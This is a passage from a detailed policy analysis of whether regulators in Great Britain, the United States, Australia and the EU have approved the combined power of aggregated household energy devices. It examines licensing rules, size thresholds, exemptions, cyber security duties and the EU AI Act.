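An aggregator that sold 100 MW and delivered 73 MW would fall seriously short, which supports the view that households limit what a fleet can do. Overrides protect less well against a sudden shock. Matching Britain's 1.8 GW loss in March 2025 would take 1.8 million of these homes acting together, and a 20% override rate would raise that number only to 2.25 million.

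Letting each household override also doesn't make the total unpredictable. If each home independently has a 20% chance of overriding, the formula for a fleet's spread gives a variation of only about 0.13 MW around the 80 MW. A correlation of 0.01 between homes would increase it to 4 MW. Hot weather, for example, might make people override together. In Ontario, the override rate was 2.8% on days that stayed below 70 °F and just over 6% on days above 80 °F.

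Households are also slow to override, and they do so more often because they are uncomfortable than because the grid is in trouble. In the Ontario experiment, homes took about three hours on average to become uncomfortably warm after the setting changed, but a grid's containment reserves have to act within about 30 seconds. Network companies and system operators may be able to impose limits faster, but household experiments don't test that.

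Low enrolment limits the total far more than overrides do. If 100,000 homes like those in California were offered $40 a month, 4,600 would join, and at 1 kW each they would supply 4.6 MW before any overrides. The meter data give a similar ceiling. Burlig and colleagues ruled out an average reduction of more than 0.05 kWh an hour across all homes that received an offer, which is 5 MW for 100,000 homes.

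The 1 kW assumption is also high. Blonz and colleagues estimate that giving smart thermostats to 100,000 Ontario households would cut demand by 8 to 11 MW between 16:00 and 17:00 on an average summer day. That is about a tenth of the 95 MW in the table, partly because many households would never activate the price response.

Studies that measure a whole home's electricity use don't need to count overrides separately. PG&E, a California utility, recruited 11,320 homes for its *Smart Thermostat Time-of-Use Automation Study* and randomly assigned them to treatment or control for each of 14 events in 2021. A home that overrides an event stays in the treatment group, so the average reduction already accounts for overrides. That average is a closer measure of a fleet's coincident response than an override rate is.

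### What a household can agree to

Peninsula Clean Energy's email told drivers that the app would charge their cars when electricity was cleanest and cheapest, and have them ready when needed. If one of the 100,000 households thinks carefully before it agrees, it can judge whether that suits its own car and budget, but not what 100 MW would do to the grid, because it can't see how many other homes have joined or when they will act.

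Even a household that knew the total was 100,000 kilowatts couldn't approve or veto it. Refusing would remove only the household's own kilowatt. All the households' agreements together still don't approve the total, since each covers a single kilowatt and the effects also fall on people who have no smart devices and agreed to nothing.

One objection is that the same is true of ordinary electricity use, as with Britain's kettles. A family that switches on its air conditioner on a hot evening can't see the region's demand either, and nobody asks it to approve the evening peak.

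This reply is a good answer to the objection that a fleet is illegitimate because households never agreed to its combined effect. But their agreements still don't amount to approval of that effect. If air conditioners can be used without consent to their combined effect, an aggregator can't cite household consent as the missing approval for its fleet.

Who chooses the timing also differs. Families switch on their air conditioners for their own varied reasons, while an aggregator can choose one minute for every home in its fleet and knows roughly how much power will move. Although somebody still chose 22:00 in Alberta, the reply works better for a shared price, since each household decides how to respond.

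Canary Media's *What kind of virtual power plant would you choose?* describes a project in which some 200 California households will help design virtual power plants around their needs. The households could influence the rules for a whole fleet of devices, not just their own, but only a body with authority over the grid could approve the fleet's size on behalf of everyone else who uses the grid.

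## What Great Britain has approved, and what it leaves out

Great Britain is the closest test of whether a body with that authority has approved the fleets, because it is writing rules for fleets that already exist. The government is creating a licence for firms that control devices in homes. Parliament is considering a bill that would make control of 300 MW or more an essential service, a legal category that already includes water supply and transport. If anyone has explicitly approved the combined power of small devices, the approval should be in these documents.

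Neither regime is in force yet. Firms that control household devices need no load control licence today, and the UK government acknowledged in June 2026 that no cyber security law applied to them either. They rely largely on the industry's own codes of practice.

### Who will need a licence

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) is designing the licence, and Ofgem will issue it. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the government's decisions of August 2026, which cover two activities. A load controller creates the signal that adjusts an appliance, or alters a signal to change what the appliance does. A flexibility service provider signs the contract with the customer. One firm can do both, and doing either without a licence or an exemption will be a crime.

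The licence covers home car chargers, electric heating, home batteries, the batteries in private cars, and equipment that controls any of these. According to Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation*, it covers heating appliances only up to 45 kW of thermal capacity and excludes public and rapid chargers. Solar inverters aren't on the list, so a manufacturer's remote access to rooftop solar seems to fall outside the licence unless the same equipment also controls a battery.

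DESNZ decides who creates a signal by looking at the kind of message that reaches the device. An instruction might be for a charger to stop until midnight and start again at 01:00. A constraint might limit it to 5 kW between 17:00 and 19:00. DESNZ counts writing either of these as load control, but not sending an incentive, such as a list of tariff prices, because the device uses the list to work out its own schedule.

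An earlier draft seemed to cover more. CMS's *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*, a law firm's summary of the draft, gave the example of a supplier whose platform sends a price signal that prompts a home energy system to pause car charging. CMS read this as load control. In August, the government decided that the licence would not cover supplying tariff data. It also stopped treating control over when a signal is sent as a separate activity, because whoever writes the signal already specifies in it when the device will act.

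The result is a licence for common controllers that leaves common signals alone.

### What a licence holder must do

The licence comes with numbered conditions, some of which apply only to one of the two activities.

| Conditions | Who must meet them | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | Both | Secure rights over the systems and staff that the service needs, enough money to meet liabilities, and suitable senior managers |
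| 6 and 7 | Both | Information for Ofgem and the minister, and openness about problems |
| 8 | Load controllers | Membership of the codes that govern the electricity industry |
| 9 | Load controllers | Cyber security |
| 10 | Load controllers | A check on the effects of their signals |
| 11 to 14 | Flexibility service providers | Fair treatment, suitable services, clear terms, freedom to leave and proportionate exit fees |

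The consumer conditions are the most developed. For example, a provider can charge a departing customer no more than the provider's direct economic loss. Before the customer signs, the provider must also explain what happens if the device later joins another company's scheme. In its guidance, Ofgem expects providers to let customers override a request. Separate product rules will require manufacturers to build an override into the device.

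Under Condition 9, load controllers below 300 MW must meet a version of the Cyber Assessment Framework, the National Cyber Security Centre's set of security outcomes. Firms have 18 months from when the licence becomes compulsory to show that they meet it, and Ofgem can allow longer.

The conditions on the grid itself are much less detailed. Under condition 8, load controllers must join the Grid Code and the Distribution Code, the technical rulebooks for the national and local networks. But DESNZ doesn't intend to set specific requirements for them in those codes. It is leaving that to the bodies that run the codes, and officials are still working out which parts need to change. A firm can apply for its licence before joining the codes if it confirms that it intends to comply.

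Condition 8 therefore gives the industry a useful way to write rules about grid stability later, though it contains no such rules itself. For example, once every licensed controller is a party to the Grid Code, a change to the code could limit how quickly any of them may raise or lower demand. Without the licence, nobody could impose that limit on a firm that had never joined the code.

Condition 10 comes closest to regulating the automatic decision. Before a load controller sends an instruction, it must consider the possible effects on the appliance and on the wider electricity system. It must also use trusted data and check it for irregularities. For example, if a price feed suddenly showed electricity at a hundredth of its usual price, a careful firm should stop before telling 50,000 batteries to charge.

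Of the 25 organisations that commented on condition 10, 14 agreed with the draft and 6 disagreed. Some objected that a load controller can't always see how devices are performing or what is happening on the network. The government accepted this and will expect firms to consider foreseeable risks and take reasonable steps against them, given the information they have, but not to prevent every bad outcome.

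This concession is fair to each firm, but it weakens the condition when several fleets act at once. A controller with 200 MW can check whether its own 200 MW would cause trouble, but it usually can't know that four competitors are about to move another 800 MW in the same minute. If all five pass their own checks, they have all complied, even though the grid has to absorb 1,000 MW.

The condition could be stronger in practice. Anyone in the business can foresee that many fleets will start at once when a popular cheap rate begins, so Ofgem could treat this as a foreseeable risk. The guidance that would settle this is still to come, and the government has asked firms what checks they already make.

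### Why 300 MW, and why nameplate capacity

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would add load control to the essential services under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. Operators of essential services must manage the risks to their computer systems, limit the damage from incidents, and report those that disrupt the service, but the regulations don't prescribe particular measures. Large load controllers would have their own version of the Cyber Assessment Framework, stricter than the one for smaller firms.

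Firms that control only industrial batteries or public chargers won't need a licence, but the bill will give them security duties if they control at least 300 MW. The UK government counted over 88,500 public charging devices in February 2026 and expects demand for between 250,000 and 550,000 in 2030.

The government justifies a high threshold as proportionate because load control firms vary widely and it wants to target the greatest sources of risk without burdening everyone else. This reasoning supports having a threshold more than it supports the specific number. The number does look sensible when compared with past failures. If a firm at the threshold lost its whole fleet at once, the disturbance would be about a sixth the size of the 1.8 GW loss that the grid survived in March 2025, so the duties would begin well before one firm could cause a loss that large.

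That margin depends on firms failing one at a time. If six firms at the threshold failed at the same time, they would together match the March 2025 loss, and the government expects about eleven firms to exceed that threshold in the first year.

Counting nameplate capacity makes the threshold easier to apply. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), a notice about exemptions that shares its main title with the August decisions, proposes the same measure for small firms, citing clarity. A firm can quickly add up the ratings of its devices, but its coincident response changes from hour to hour. Firms that face criminal penalties for operating without a licence must be able to tell whether they need one.

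Nameplate capacity also suits a security rule because a firm can't avoid the rule by arguing that most of its devices are usually idle. An intruder would attack when they were in use. But nameplate capacity is a poor measure of the disturbance an attack would cause, which would be well below 300 MW if most of the chargers were idle, and up to 600 MW if batteries switched from charging to discharging.

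### When the rules start

The timetable has already slipped. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025) set out a plan in December 2025 to open licence applications by the end of 2026. The June 2026 consultation on large load controllers still assumed this date. It also gave inconsistent dates for the security framework for those firms, with autumn 2026 in its summary and late 2026 in its next steps. The August decisions are more recent and deal directly with the licence, so their dates take precedence.

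| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Licence regulations go before Parliament | Autumn 2026 |
| Licence applications open | March 2027 |
| The cyber security bill becomes law | Spring 2027 |
| Duties for controllers of 300 MW or more take effect | Around autumn 2027 |
| Licence becomes compulsory | March 2028 |
| Firms licensed from the start meet the standard for smaller controllers | September 2029 |
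| Large controllers fully meet theirs | End of 2029 |

The dates for the bill are less certain because the government doesn't fully control them. Peers were still debating it in autumn 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government had proposed 64 amendments and Lord Holmes had proposed another 48. The licence also depends on both Houses approving the regulations.

Fleets can therefore keep growing for well over a year before any of them needs a licence, and for about three years before the largest must fully meet the security standard. These rules don't show that Britain has approved today's fleets.

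### Licences that take effect without a decision

Some firms may receive a licence because Ofgem didn't process their application in time. Under Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), the deadline is nine months, after which the licence is automatically treated as granted under regulation 19(5) of the Provision of Services Regulations 2009.

Ofgem introduced the automatic licence to protect businesses that are already running. Without it, a firm could apply in good time and still have to stop serving its customers in March 2028 because the regulator was slow. A firm that applies when the window opens in March 2027 should have either a decision or an automatic licence by December. A firm that applies after June 2027 can't count on an automatic licence before the requirement begins.

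Ofgem may never need the rule, since it expects to finish the first applications in time. It has also reduced the work by asking for less evidence from electricity suppliers, which it has already vetted, than from newcomers. It will reconsider the nine-month limit once applications are more evenly spread.

A firm with an automatic licence must meet the same conditions as any other licensed firm. Ofgem could later revoke the licence, as a last resort, if the firm breached the NIS Regulations. But a firm could hold such a licence without any official having decided that it was fit to run its fleet. Ofgem's summary of the rule makes no exception for large fleets, so a firm with a 400 MW fleet could apparently get its licence this way as easily as one with a 4 MW fleet.

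Parliament would still have decided that firms of this kind may operate with a licence, and Ofgem would have decided that an application is approved if it has not responded after nine months. Those are real decisions about the class of firms, but an individual firm would be approved only because nine months had passed.

### Control for the customer's benefit

The notice proposes three exemptions. The order that would create them is dated 2027, so they are still proposals. Responses to the notice closed on 7 September 2026. Class A would cover appliances outside the licence's list. Class B would cover providers whose customers are all larger businesses, which the government thinks can negotiate for themselves.

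Class C matters much more. It exempts control that is only for the customer's benefit and provides no service to network operators or wholesale traders. The exemption would mainly help manufacturers whose software improves how their own products run.

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 home chargers rated at 7 kW each. Its cloud service looks up each owner's tariff and sends each charger a schedule for the cheapest hours. Those schedules are instructions, so the manufacturer is a load controller under the new definition, with 700 MW of nameplate capacity. But it sells nothing to NESO and has no contract with an electricity trader, so Class C exempts it. If most of its customers have a cheap rate that starts at midnight, chargers drawing hundreds of megawatts could start around then, although charger rules on random delays should stagger their starts over the first few minutes.

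The exemption would free this manufacturer from condition 10's check and from the duty to join the Grid Code. The bill would probably still apply, because it covers any organisation that controls at least 300 MW of relevant appliances through load control signals, whether or not it needs a licence. The manufacturer would have to protect its servers against an intruder who wanted to start every charger at once, but it could keep starting them all at once itself when electricity is cheap.

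The manufacturer would need a licence if it signed a contract that let an electricity trader use the same chargers, even if the chargers kept to the same schedule. DESNZ bases the test on whether a firm trades, provides flexibility services or has contracts with those who do. The test doesn't consider the amount of power, so Class C has no upper limit.

The government argues that the licence exists to support flexibility that helps run the electricity system, and that regulating other activity could capture businesses that "do not present a direct flexibility benefit to the electricity system". This shows that exempt firms don't sell the system anything, but they may still affect it. In 2024, the government suggested that shifting demand in response to a time-of-use tariff could count as load control, because it can benefit the supplier.

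There is still a good case for the exemption. Eleven of the 31 organisations that commented on the earlier definition of a load controller disagreed with it, and several feared it would capture routine software that saves customers money. Some warned that manufacturers would remove smart features to avoid needing a licence. Ofgem can also verify contracts more easily than intentions. A size limit would address the 700 MW example without affecting most manufacturers, but the proposal doesn't include one.

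Some operators of large fleets would still need a licence. Kraken offers home devices to NESO through the Balancing Mechanism, which is the kind of service the licence covers. A supplier that trades in the wholesale market and sends charging schedules would also need a licence, even if it claimed that its trading was unrelated to the schedules.

### Platforms that only send information

A company that publishes prices, weather forecasts or the carbon intensity of electricity won't need a licence, however many devices follow its data. If a charger contains its own scheduling software, nobody outside the home sends it a load control signal. A hundred thousand chargers could therefore use the same carbon forecast and start in the same half-hour without any of the companies involved being a load controller.

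The boundary is not entirely clear. In its list of examples, DESNZ exempts a data platform that doesn't configure the appliance and doesn't know how it is likely to respond. A platform with a year of meter data would know how its customers' chargers respond to a cheap hour. The next example, in which a supplier sends its tariff prices to a device, has no condition about knowledge. If the final rules made knowledge part of the test, a supplier that deliberately designed prices to shift a fleet's electricity use might need a licence. Otherwise, it could direct much of the fleet's behaviour through prices alone, without a licence.

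Licensing the data would be a clumsy remedy, because the publisher of a carbon forecast can't instruct the chargers, and altering the forecast to spread out their charging would make it misleading. It is therefore reasonable to leave information platforms out of the licence, but even a fully enforced licence won't cover everything that makes devices act at the same time.

### Fifty small firms

The government is also considering exempting small firms from the licence, with possible limits of 1, 5, 10 and 35 MW. One option would exempt only small load controllers, another would also exempt small flexibility service providers, and a third would exempt neither. The argument for an exemption is that the licence could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue, according to internal government analysis, though the government admits that its evidence on costs is limited.

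Suppose fifty firms each control 9 MW, or about 1,350 home chargers. Together they control 450 MW, but under a 10 MW limit every one of them would be exempt. A single firm with the same 67,500 chargers would normally need a licence, and it would also have the duties of an essential service because it would be over 300 MW.

The number of exempt firms needed to match the 1.8 GW loss depends heavily on the limit chosen. In this table, the charger numbers come from the notice, and the last column assumes that firms are just below each limit.

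| Limit | Home chargers at the limit | Exempt firms needed for 1.8 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 130 | About 1,800 |
| 5 MW | 750 | About 360 |
| 10 MW | 1,500 | About 180 |
| 35 MW | 5,250 | About 52 |

The figure of fifty firms is only an illustration. Only 18 of the organisations that answered Ofgem's consultation expected to fall within the licence, and half of those were electricity suppliers. Exempt firms are unlikely ever to add up to a large total under a 1 MW limit, but this is easier to imagine under a 35 MW limit.

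The government answers that an incident at one small load controller would be local and short-lived, and unlikely to have national effects. This is convincing for one firm, since losing 9 MW is trivial on a grid that has survived a loss two hundred times as large. The government also recognises that the danger is greater where one firm's devices cluster in a small area, and might deal with that in a later phase of the licence.

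But the answer depends on the word "one". Suppose each of the fifty fleets draws either nothing or its full 9 MW, with equal chance, so that each has a standard deviation of 4.5 MW. If the fleets act independently, the formula for a fleet's spread gives their total a standard deviation of about 32 MW. If they all follow the same price exactly, it is 225 MW, about seven times as large. The exemption treats the fifty firms as though their fleets always acted independently.

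If all fifty firms bought their schedules from a single software company, the exemption for small firms wouldn't cover that company. It would be creating the signals, so under the definition it would count as a load controller with 450 MW. The exemption would still cover the fifty firms if they wrote their own schedules but followed the same market price, or rented servers from the same cloud provider, whose failure could stop all fifty at once.

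The government could also attach conditions to the exemption, and suggests requiring small firms to hold a certificate in Cyber Essentials, a basic British security standard. Ofgem might have little capacity to check that they comply. Certification would make each firm harder to attack, but it wouldn't stop all fifty from choosing the same half-hour of cheap electricity.

Licensing the fifty firms wouldn't stop that either. The licence doesn't limit how much power can move at once, and each firm, checking under condition 10, would find its own 9 MW harmless. Exempting the firms would mainly give up the power to bring them under future Grid Code rules. If the industry later wrote a rule to prevent simultaneous starts, only licensed firms would have to follow it.

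### Permission for firms, without a total

The licence permits automatic control. Its definition covers anyone who creates a load control signal, whether a person or a program writes it, and no condition requires a person to approve a schedule before it goes out. The conditions also do not distinguish a learned model from a fixed timer. A firm that uses either must have secure systems, honest contracts and sensible checks on its data.

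None of the conditions in the August decisions sets a cap on megawatts, either for one firm or for all firms together. The government has not yet published the final text, but it has described most of its changes as minor, and none of them introduces a cap. The 300 MW threshold is the only large figure with legal force, and a firm that crosses it takes on extra duties but does not need new permission to grow.

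The government's aim of 10 to 12 GW of consumer-led flexibility by 2030 is the best candidate for an approved total. Ministers have published that figure and repeated it in the documents that create the licence, so some people in government have thought about the scale. One could argue that, through the target and the licence together, Britain has approved both the activity and its size.

That argument shows political support for large fleets, but not explicit approval. The target isn't limited to automatic devices, and it measures useful flexibility, not the largest swing the devices could cause. Nobody would break a rule if the total reached 15 GW. The decision comes from a department that wants to encourage flexibility, and the documents don't show that NESO has agreed to manage 12 GW moving at the same time.

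Defenders of the licence can reply that governments usually approve things this way. A driving licence certifies a driver but doesn't limit traffic, while other bodies build the roads and set the speed limits. On this view, Britain only needs to certify the firms, and NESO and the network companies can manage the firms' combined effects.

The comparison has the same weakness as the one with air conditioners, since one firm can time a whole fleet. But the licence and the bill come close to an explicit grant for a firm that controls 500 MW, because Parliament would know that such firms existed and would have named the activity and set duties for firms above a stated size. Britain has made no equivalent decision about the combined power of all the firms, or about anything that Class C and the price platforms leave out.

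Ofgem plans to introduce a common register of devices that take part in flexibility markets by September 2027. The register should give NESO and the local network operators a fuller count of the devices that firms control. But a charger that only follows its owner's tariff sells nothing in those markets, so its owner would have no obvious reason to register it.

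## What the United States, Europe and Australia have approved

Other jurisdictions use different tools from Britain's, so comparing them means asking the same four questions about each: who must register, at what size, what officials examine, and whether anyone assesses several fleets together.

### A right to enter American markets

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most wholesale electricity markets, while the states regulate the utilities that serve homes. FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires regional market operators to admit groups of small devices. As PV Tech's *'Victory for grid reliability' as FERC order opens US wholesale markets* explains, each device typically provides 1 kW to 10 MW, often too little to meet a market's minimum size on its own. The order caps that minimum at 100 kW for a group, about the output of twenty home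 batteries.

A firm gains a right to take part at FERC's 100 kW threshold, whereas Britain's 300 MW threshold is where a firm takes on duties. FERC's order doesn't cap the combined power of the groups that use it.

Before devices join a group, the order gives the local utility up to 60 days to review whether their participation would endanger its network. A careful utility could notice that five groups share the same wires. But the review concerns local safety, so it wouldn't show how fleets in a dozen states could affect the frequency of the grid they share.

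Most markets are still putting Order 2222 into effect. *Grid under pressure*, a review by the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that only California had finished by January 2026. ISO-NE, which runs New England's market, has scheduled its main changes for 1 November 2026. PJM won't open its energy market to these groups until February 2028, and RTO Insider's *FERC Permits 2030 Finish Date for MISO Order 2222 Compliance* (2025) reports that MISO, which runs the central states' market, won't fully accept them until 2030. The order doesn't cover Texas, because FERC doesn't regulate ERCOT's market. The order therefore can't have approved the gigawatts that American companies already claim.

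States can also keep some aggregators out. Under an older FERC rule, a market operator must reject an aggregator's offers to reduce demand if the state regulator has prohibited them and the customers' utility distributes more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. For customers of smaller utilities, the operator can accept these offers only if the regulator has permitted them.

FERC began reconsidering the prohibition in 2021 but dropped the inquiry in April 2026. The commissioners concluded in *Participation of Aggregators of Retail Demand Response Customers* (2026) that demand response hadn't changed enough to justify removing the prohibition, and noted strong opposition from state regulators. Commissioner Chang added that states can impose conditions instead of a complete ban. Missouri, for example, lets aggregators serve only commercial and industrial customers with demand of at least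 100 kW, which excludes homes.

States can refuse to admit aggregators, and Missouri has done so for a whole class of fleets. Admitting them is also a decision, but the permission covers every aggregator that qualifies, however much power they control in total.

### A licence with one audit

Maryland licenses aggregators through an application that took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order on Electric Utilities' VPP/DER Conceptual Reports* (2026), the commission's cyber security office explains that the commission can audit an aggregator's security only when it grants the licence, because aggregators aren't regulated utilities. An aggregator could have its only audit when it has 2 MW of devices and an attack on it would barely matter, then grow to 400 MW over the next five years.

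Maryland's utilities objected to having to enforce the standards. The commission decided in May 2026 that the utilities should report breaches they notice. Its office can then investigate the breaches and, if necessary, punish them through the licence.

The same order shows that the state is far from assessing several fleets together. Three of its utilities must send the commission confidential quarterly reports on registered devices, and a working group will compare the costs of a central registry and separate ones. The three utilities don't expect to connect other companies' devices to their own control software until the end of 2028. The commission declined to speed this up because the costs and benefits were unclear, and because PJM will have the right to dispatch groups of devices that enter its markets. That right won't cover chargers that only follow a tariff.

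Maryland may well be ahead of most states. Hickman and Jewell's *FERC Order 2222 & DER Policy and Implementation Report* (2026) found that no state had a fully developed framework for coordinating such fleets by early 2026.

### A registry built for power stations

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Companies on its registry must comply, and WECC's *Reliability Fundamentals* says they can face penalties if they don't. The registry is meant to cover companies that could disturb the whole system, so large aggregators might seem to belong on it.

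The size thresholds for registration are low enough to include them. A power station normally has to register if its capacity is about 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts) or more, and a local network company if it serves more than 75 MW of demand. Changes that NERC developed in 2023 and 2024 extended the registry to solar farms, wind farms and batteries as small as 20 MVA.

But those 20 MVA must reach the grid through a common connection point at 60 kilovolts or more. Four thousand home batteries of 5 kW can match a 20 MW solar farm, but they connect at low voltage in four thousand places. Controlling a hundred times as many wouldn't by itself require a company to register, since it would own neither a power station nor a network.

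The criteria make sense for the failures that NERC has traditionally worried about, because a fault on one power line can disconnect an entire solar farm but not four thousand homes scattered across a state. However, a faulty command from the controller those homes share could disconnect all of them.

NERC is starting to address the combined capability of small resources in other ways. In a March 2026 letter, it supported a registry of these resources, partly to track their growing aggregate capability (NERC, 2026). According to FERC (2026), NERC has also asked for approval of a formal definition of these resources and a revised standard for the data in grid models. Both steps would help planners see the devices, but neither would make an aggregator answerable to NERC.

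### What Illinois authorised

State commissions approve utilities' programmes one at a time, and their orders are the best American evidence of explicit approval. In summer 2026, the Illinois Commerce Commission approved a "scheduled dispatch virtual power plant" for Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the Chicago area's utility. According to Utility Dive, the programme discharges enrolled batteries when demand is high. Customers commit to five consecutive summers, each from 1 June to 30 September, and ComEd pays them for the energy their batteries supply to its network during peaks.

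A state law signed that January required the programme. Canary Media's *Virtual power plants may soon provide more electricity to Illinois' grid* reports that the bill scheduled home batteries at both of the state's large utilities to discharge from 4 to 6 p.m. on weekdays. Either utility could ask the commission for different hours.

The other utility's tariff, Ameren Illinois' *Rider SD VPP* (2026), uses the schedule from the bill. The utility or its contractor must have the authority to monitor or control each battery, and the customer must let the utility take any action it needs to reach the battery's communication system. Payment depends on average output across all the scheduled hours, so a customer whose battery misses half of them is paid half as much.

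The programme pays $10 per kilowatt, so a battery that delivers 5 kW in every scheduled hour earns $50 a summer. The state's battery rebate is worth much more, at $300 per kilowatt-hour of storage, or $3,000 for a 10 kWh battery. Since June 2026, customers have had to join the programme to get the rebate.

If 20,000 of these batteries joined, they would all start at 4 p.m. and together supply 100 MW until 6 p.m. Regulators usually leave such coordination to software or prices, but here the commission has approved the start time, the devices and the party in charge, so this is not a case of small decisions adding up without anyone's permission.

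The tariff would be an explicit grant if it stated a scale, but it limits neither the number of batteries nor their combined power. The law requires the state's utilities to deploy 3 GW of energy storage by 2030, but that goal covers storage in general and doesn't set how much may discharge at 4 p.m. By the end of 2028, when the programme will probably have run for two summers, Ameren must report on the number of participants and their effects on the wholesale market and the network.

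A broader programme must follow, covering thermostats, electric cars and independent aggregators with at least 100 kW, with commission approval due by the end of 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Virtual power plant program*, each utility's tariff must set the maximum number and length of events, and the months, days and hours in which they can happen. Utilities must also report the enrolled capacity every year. These rules limit the use of a fleet more tightly than anything in the British licence, but they don't limit how much power moves when the devices act. The law also makes it state policy to maximise the use of virtual power plants, so a cap on the total would be surprising.

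The Illinois commission approved a second ComEd programme, for thermostats and thermal storage, on 24 June 2026. In *How Illinois is Unlocking Access to Significant VPP Capacity*, Advanced Energy United, a trade group that helped to negotiate the programme, expects it to start in May 2027. ComEd could then call on hundreds of thousands of thermostats and free up hundreds of megawatts at short notice. People who told the manufacturer during installation that they were willing to help the grid won't need to sign up again.

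This comes closer to approval of large-scale flexible control, because ComEd would choose when the manufacturers adjust the thermostats. But the megawatt figure is the trade group's estimate, and ComEd still has to evaluate whether the programme is worth its cost.

Commissioner Chang mentions a virtual power plant programme in Virginia with a target of 450 MW, more than Sunrun and its partners say they have ready in the state today. Like Britain's target for 2030, the target isn't a ceiling, and fleets outside the programme don't count towards it, but a regulator in Virginia could at least point to a number that officials had considered.

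### Australia's voluntary dispatch

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the eastern market, has dealt more directly with devices that follow prices. Its *Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (2024) creates a "dispatch mode", which starts on 23 May 2027. A retailer will be able to combine its customers' devices into a single resource, bid it into the market and follow AEMO's instructions, much as a power station does. The instructions will apply to the combined resource, so the retailer can decide which batteries respond.

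Fleets that join will get the assessment that the British licence lacks. Every five minutes, AEMO's dispatch process evaluates all the bids together, and AEMO then tells each participant what to do. If five fleets bid to discharge at the same price, AEMO will know before they act and can schedule other generators around them.

But joining is voluntary, for three reasons. The AEMC thought strict requirements would discourage firms, which are still learning to control large numbers of home devices. It also judged that the first fleets would be too small to have much effect on the system's security, so leniency carried little risk. And most of the benefit of joining goes to electricity consumers as a whole, while the firm pays for the communications and data sharing.

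To offset that cost, AEMO can pay firms to join during the first five years, up to A$50 million in total unless governments add more. Firms can also leave for up to 18 months at a time, which would let them, for example, take part in summer but not in winter.

The AEMC expects most price-responsive resources to stay out. It thinks the first to join will be groups of mid-sized batteries, such as several of 4.9 MW each, rather than homes. Each of those is just under the 5 MW threshold at which an owner normally has to bid a single battery into dispatch. No such threshold forces a fleet of home batteries to join, so a retailer could have 500 MW of them and stay out.

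According to modelling for the AEMC, if all these resources stayed outside dispatch, the resulting forecast errors would waste between A$1.47 billion and A$1.83 billion by 2050. Dispatch mode would save roughly half of that, about A$834 million, weighted by the likelihood of different levels of uptake. These figures measure inefficiency, not the risk of a blackout, but they suggest that the AEMC never expected the rule to bring in all the devices.

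The AEMC also considered requiring retailers to forecast how their own customers would respond to prices. It saw considerable merit in this because retailers know which customers have contracts that follow the price. But it decided the change wasn't yet warranted because the devices weren't making it materially harder for AEMO to forecast, and it required the monitoring that AEMO and the AER now carry out.

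Australian regulators examined the combined effect of these devices and postponed a decision, but the facts behind that judgement have changed quickly. In December 2024, the AEMC counted just over 50,000 small battery systems installed in seven years. Australians installed more than twice that number between April and June 2026.

AEMC's *Small changes to Integrating Price-Responsive Resources rule* (2026) made five amendments in May. Four are mainly administrative. They have AEMO recover incentive payments monthly, postpone an update to a procedure on frequency payments, complete a definition of how fast resources must be able to change output, and confirm that fleets that have temporarily withdrawn can still sell some reserves.

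The other amendment gives AEMO more control over fleets that repeatedly fail to follow instructions. The original rule would have let it cap their output or consumption, but AEMO found that a cap would be neither effective nor practical. From May 2027, it will instead be able to direct such a fleet to follow a specified profile of output and consumption as far as practicable. This is a strong power over an entire fleet, but it applies only to firms that have volunteered for dispatch.

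### European rules on access, security and AI

The EU's 2019 Electricity Directive requires member states to let customers take part in all electricity markets through aggregators, alongside generators. Like Order 2222, it establishes a right to take part in markets. A planned network code on demand response would add common rules on how aggregators qualify, how buyers measure what aggregators deliver and how network companies communicate their limits. ACER sent its proposal for the code to the European Commission in March 2025, but the code will not be binding until the Commission adopts it.

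Local network companies in the EU can already assess some combined effects. Under the EU's 2017 guideline on system operation, a local company can set temporary limits on reserves connected to its wires before anyone activates them. If three fleets sell reserves in the same town, the company can take all three into account. This power doesn't cover batteries that respond only to prices and sell no reserves.

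Two European cyber security laws cover aggregators, and they measure size differently. The NIS2 directive of 2022 generally applies to firms with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million. A software firm with 40 staff and revenue below €10 million could therefore control a gigawatt of chargers without being covered, although its government could still apply the directive to it if a failure might cause serious harm.

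The EU's network code on cyber security, in force since June 2024, uses a more relevant measure. It ranks firms by how much a cyber attack on them could affect electricity flows between countries, and firms above a "high-impact" or "critical-impact" threshold must meet extra requirements. The code also calls for regional and EU-wide risk assessments, which could consider attacks on several aggregators at once but would be less likely to consider several aggregators whose systems are secure but all respond to the same price.

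The EU's AI Act of 2024 is different because it regulates how software makes decisions. It would classify an aggregator's software as high-risk if the software counts as an AI system and its provider intends it to be a safety component in the management or operation of the electricity supply.

The Act applies only if the software counts as AI. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude programs that only speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation, so a program that picks the cheapest charging hours from tomorrow's prices would probably fall outside the Act. A learned model of how each home responds to heat is more likely to be covered.

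The harder question is whether it is a safety component. The Act defines this as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For infrastructure, the preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Water-pressure monitors are one example.

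A learned model that chooses when 100,000 car chargers run isn't a safety component under the preamble's description, because its purpose is to save money and the service can't function without it. Someone could still argue that it is one, because a malfunction might start 700 MW of charging at the worst possible moment, which would endanger people if it caused a blackout. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail for ordinary charging software. The case for calling a model a safety component is much stronger if it disconnects chargers to stop a transformer from overheating.

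This conclusion is based on the wording of the Act. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines with examples of high-risk systems by 2 February 2026. A clear example involving an aggregator would be better evidence than the wording alone.

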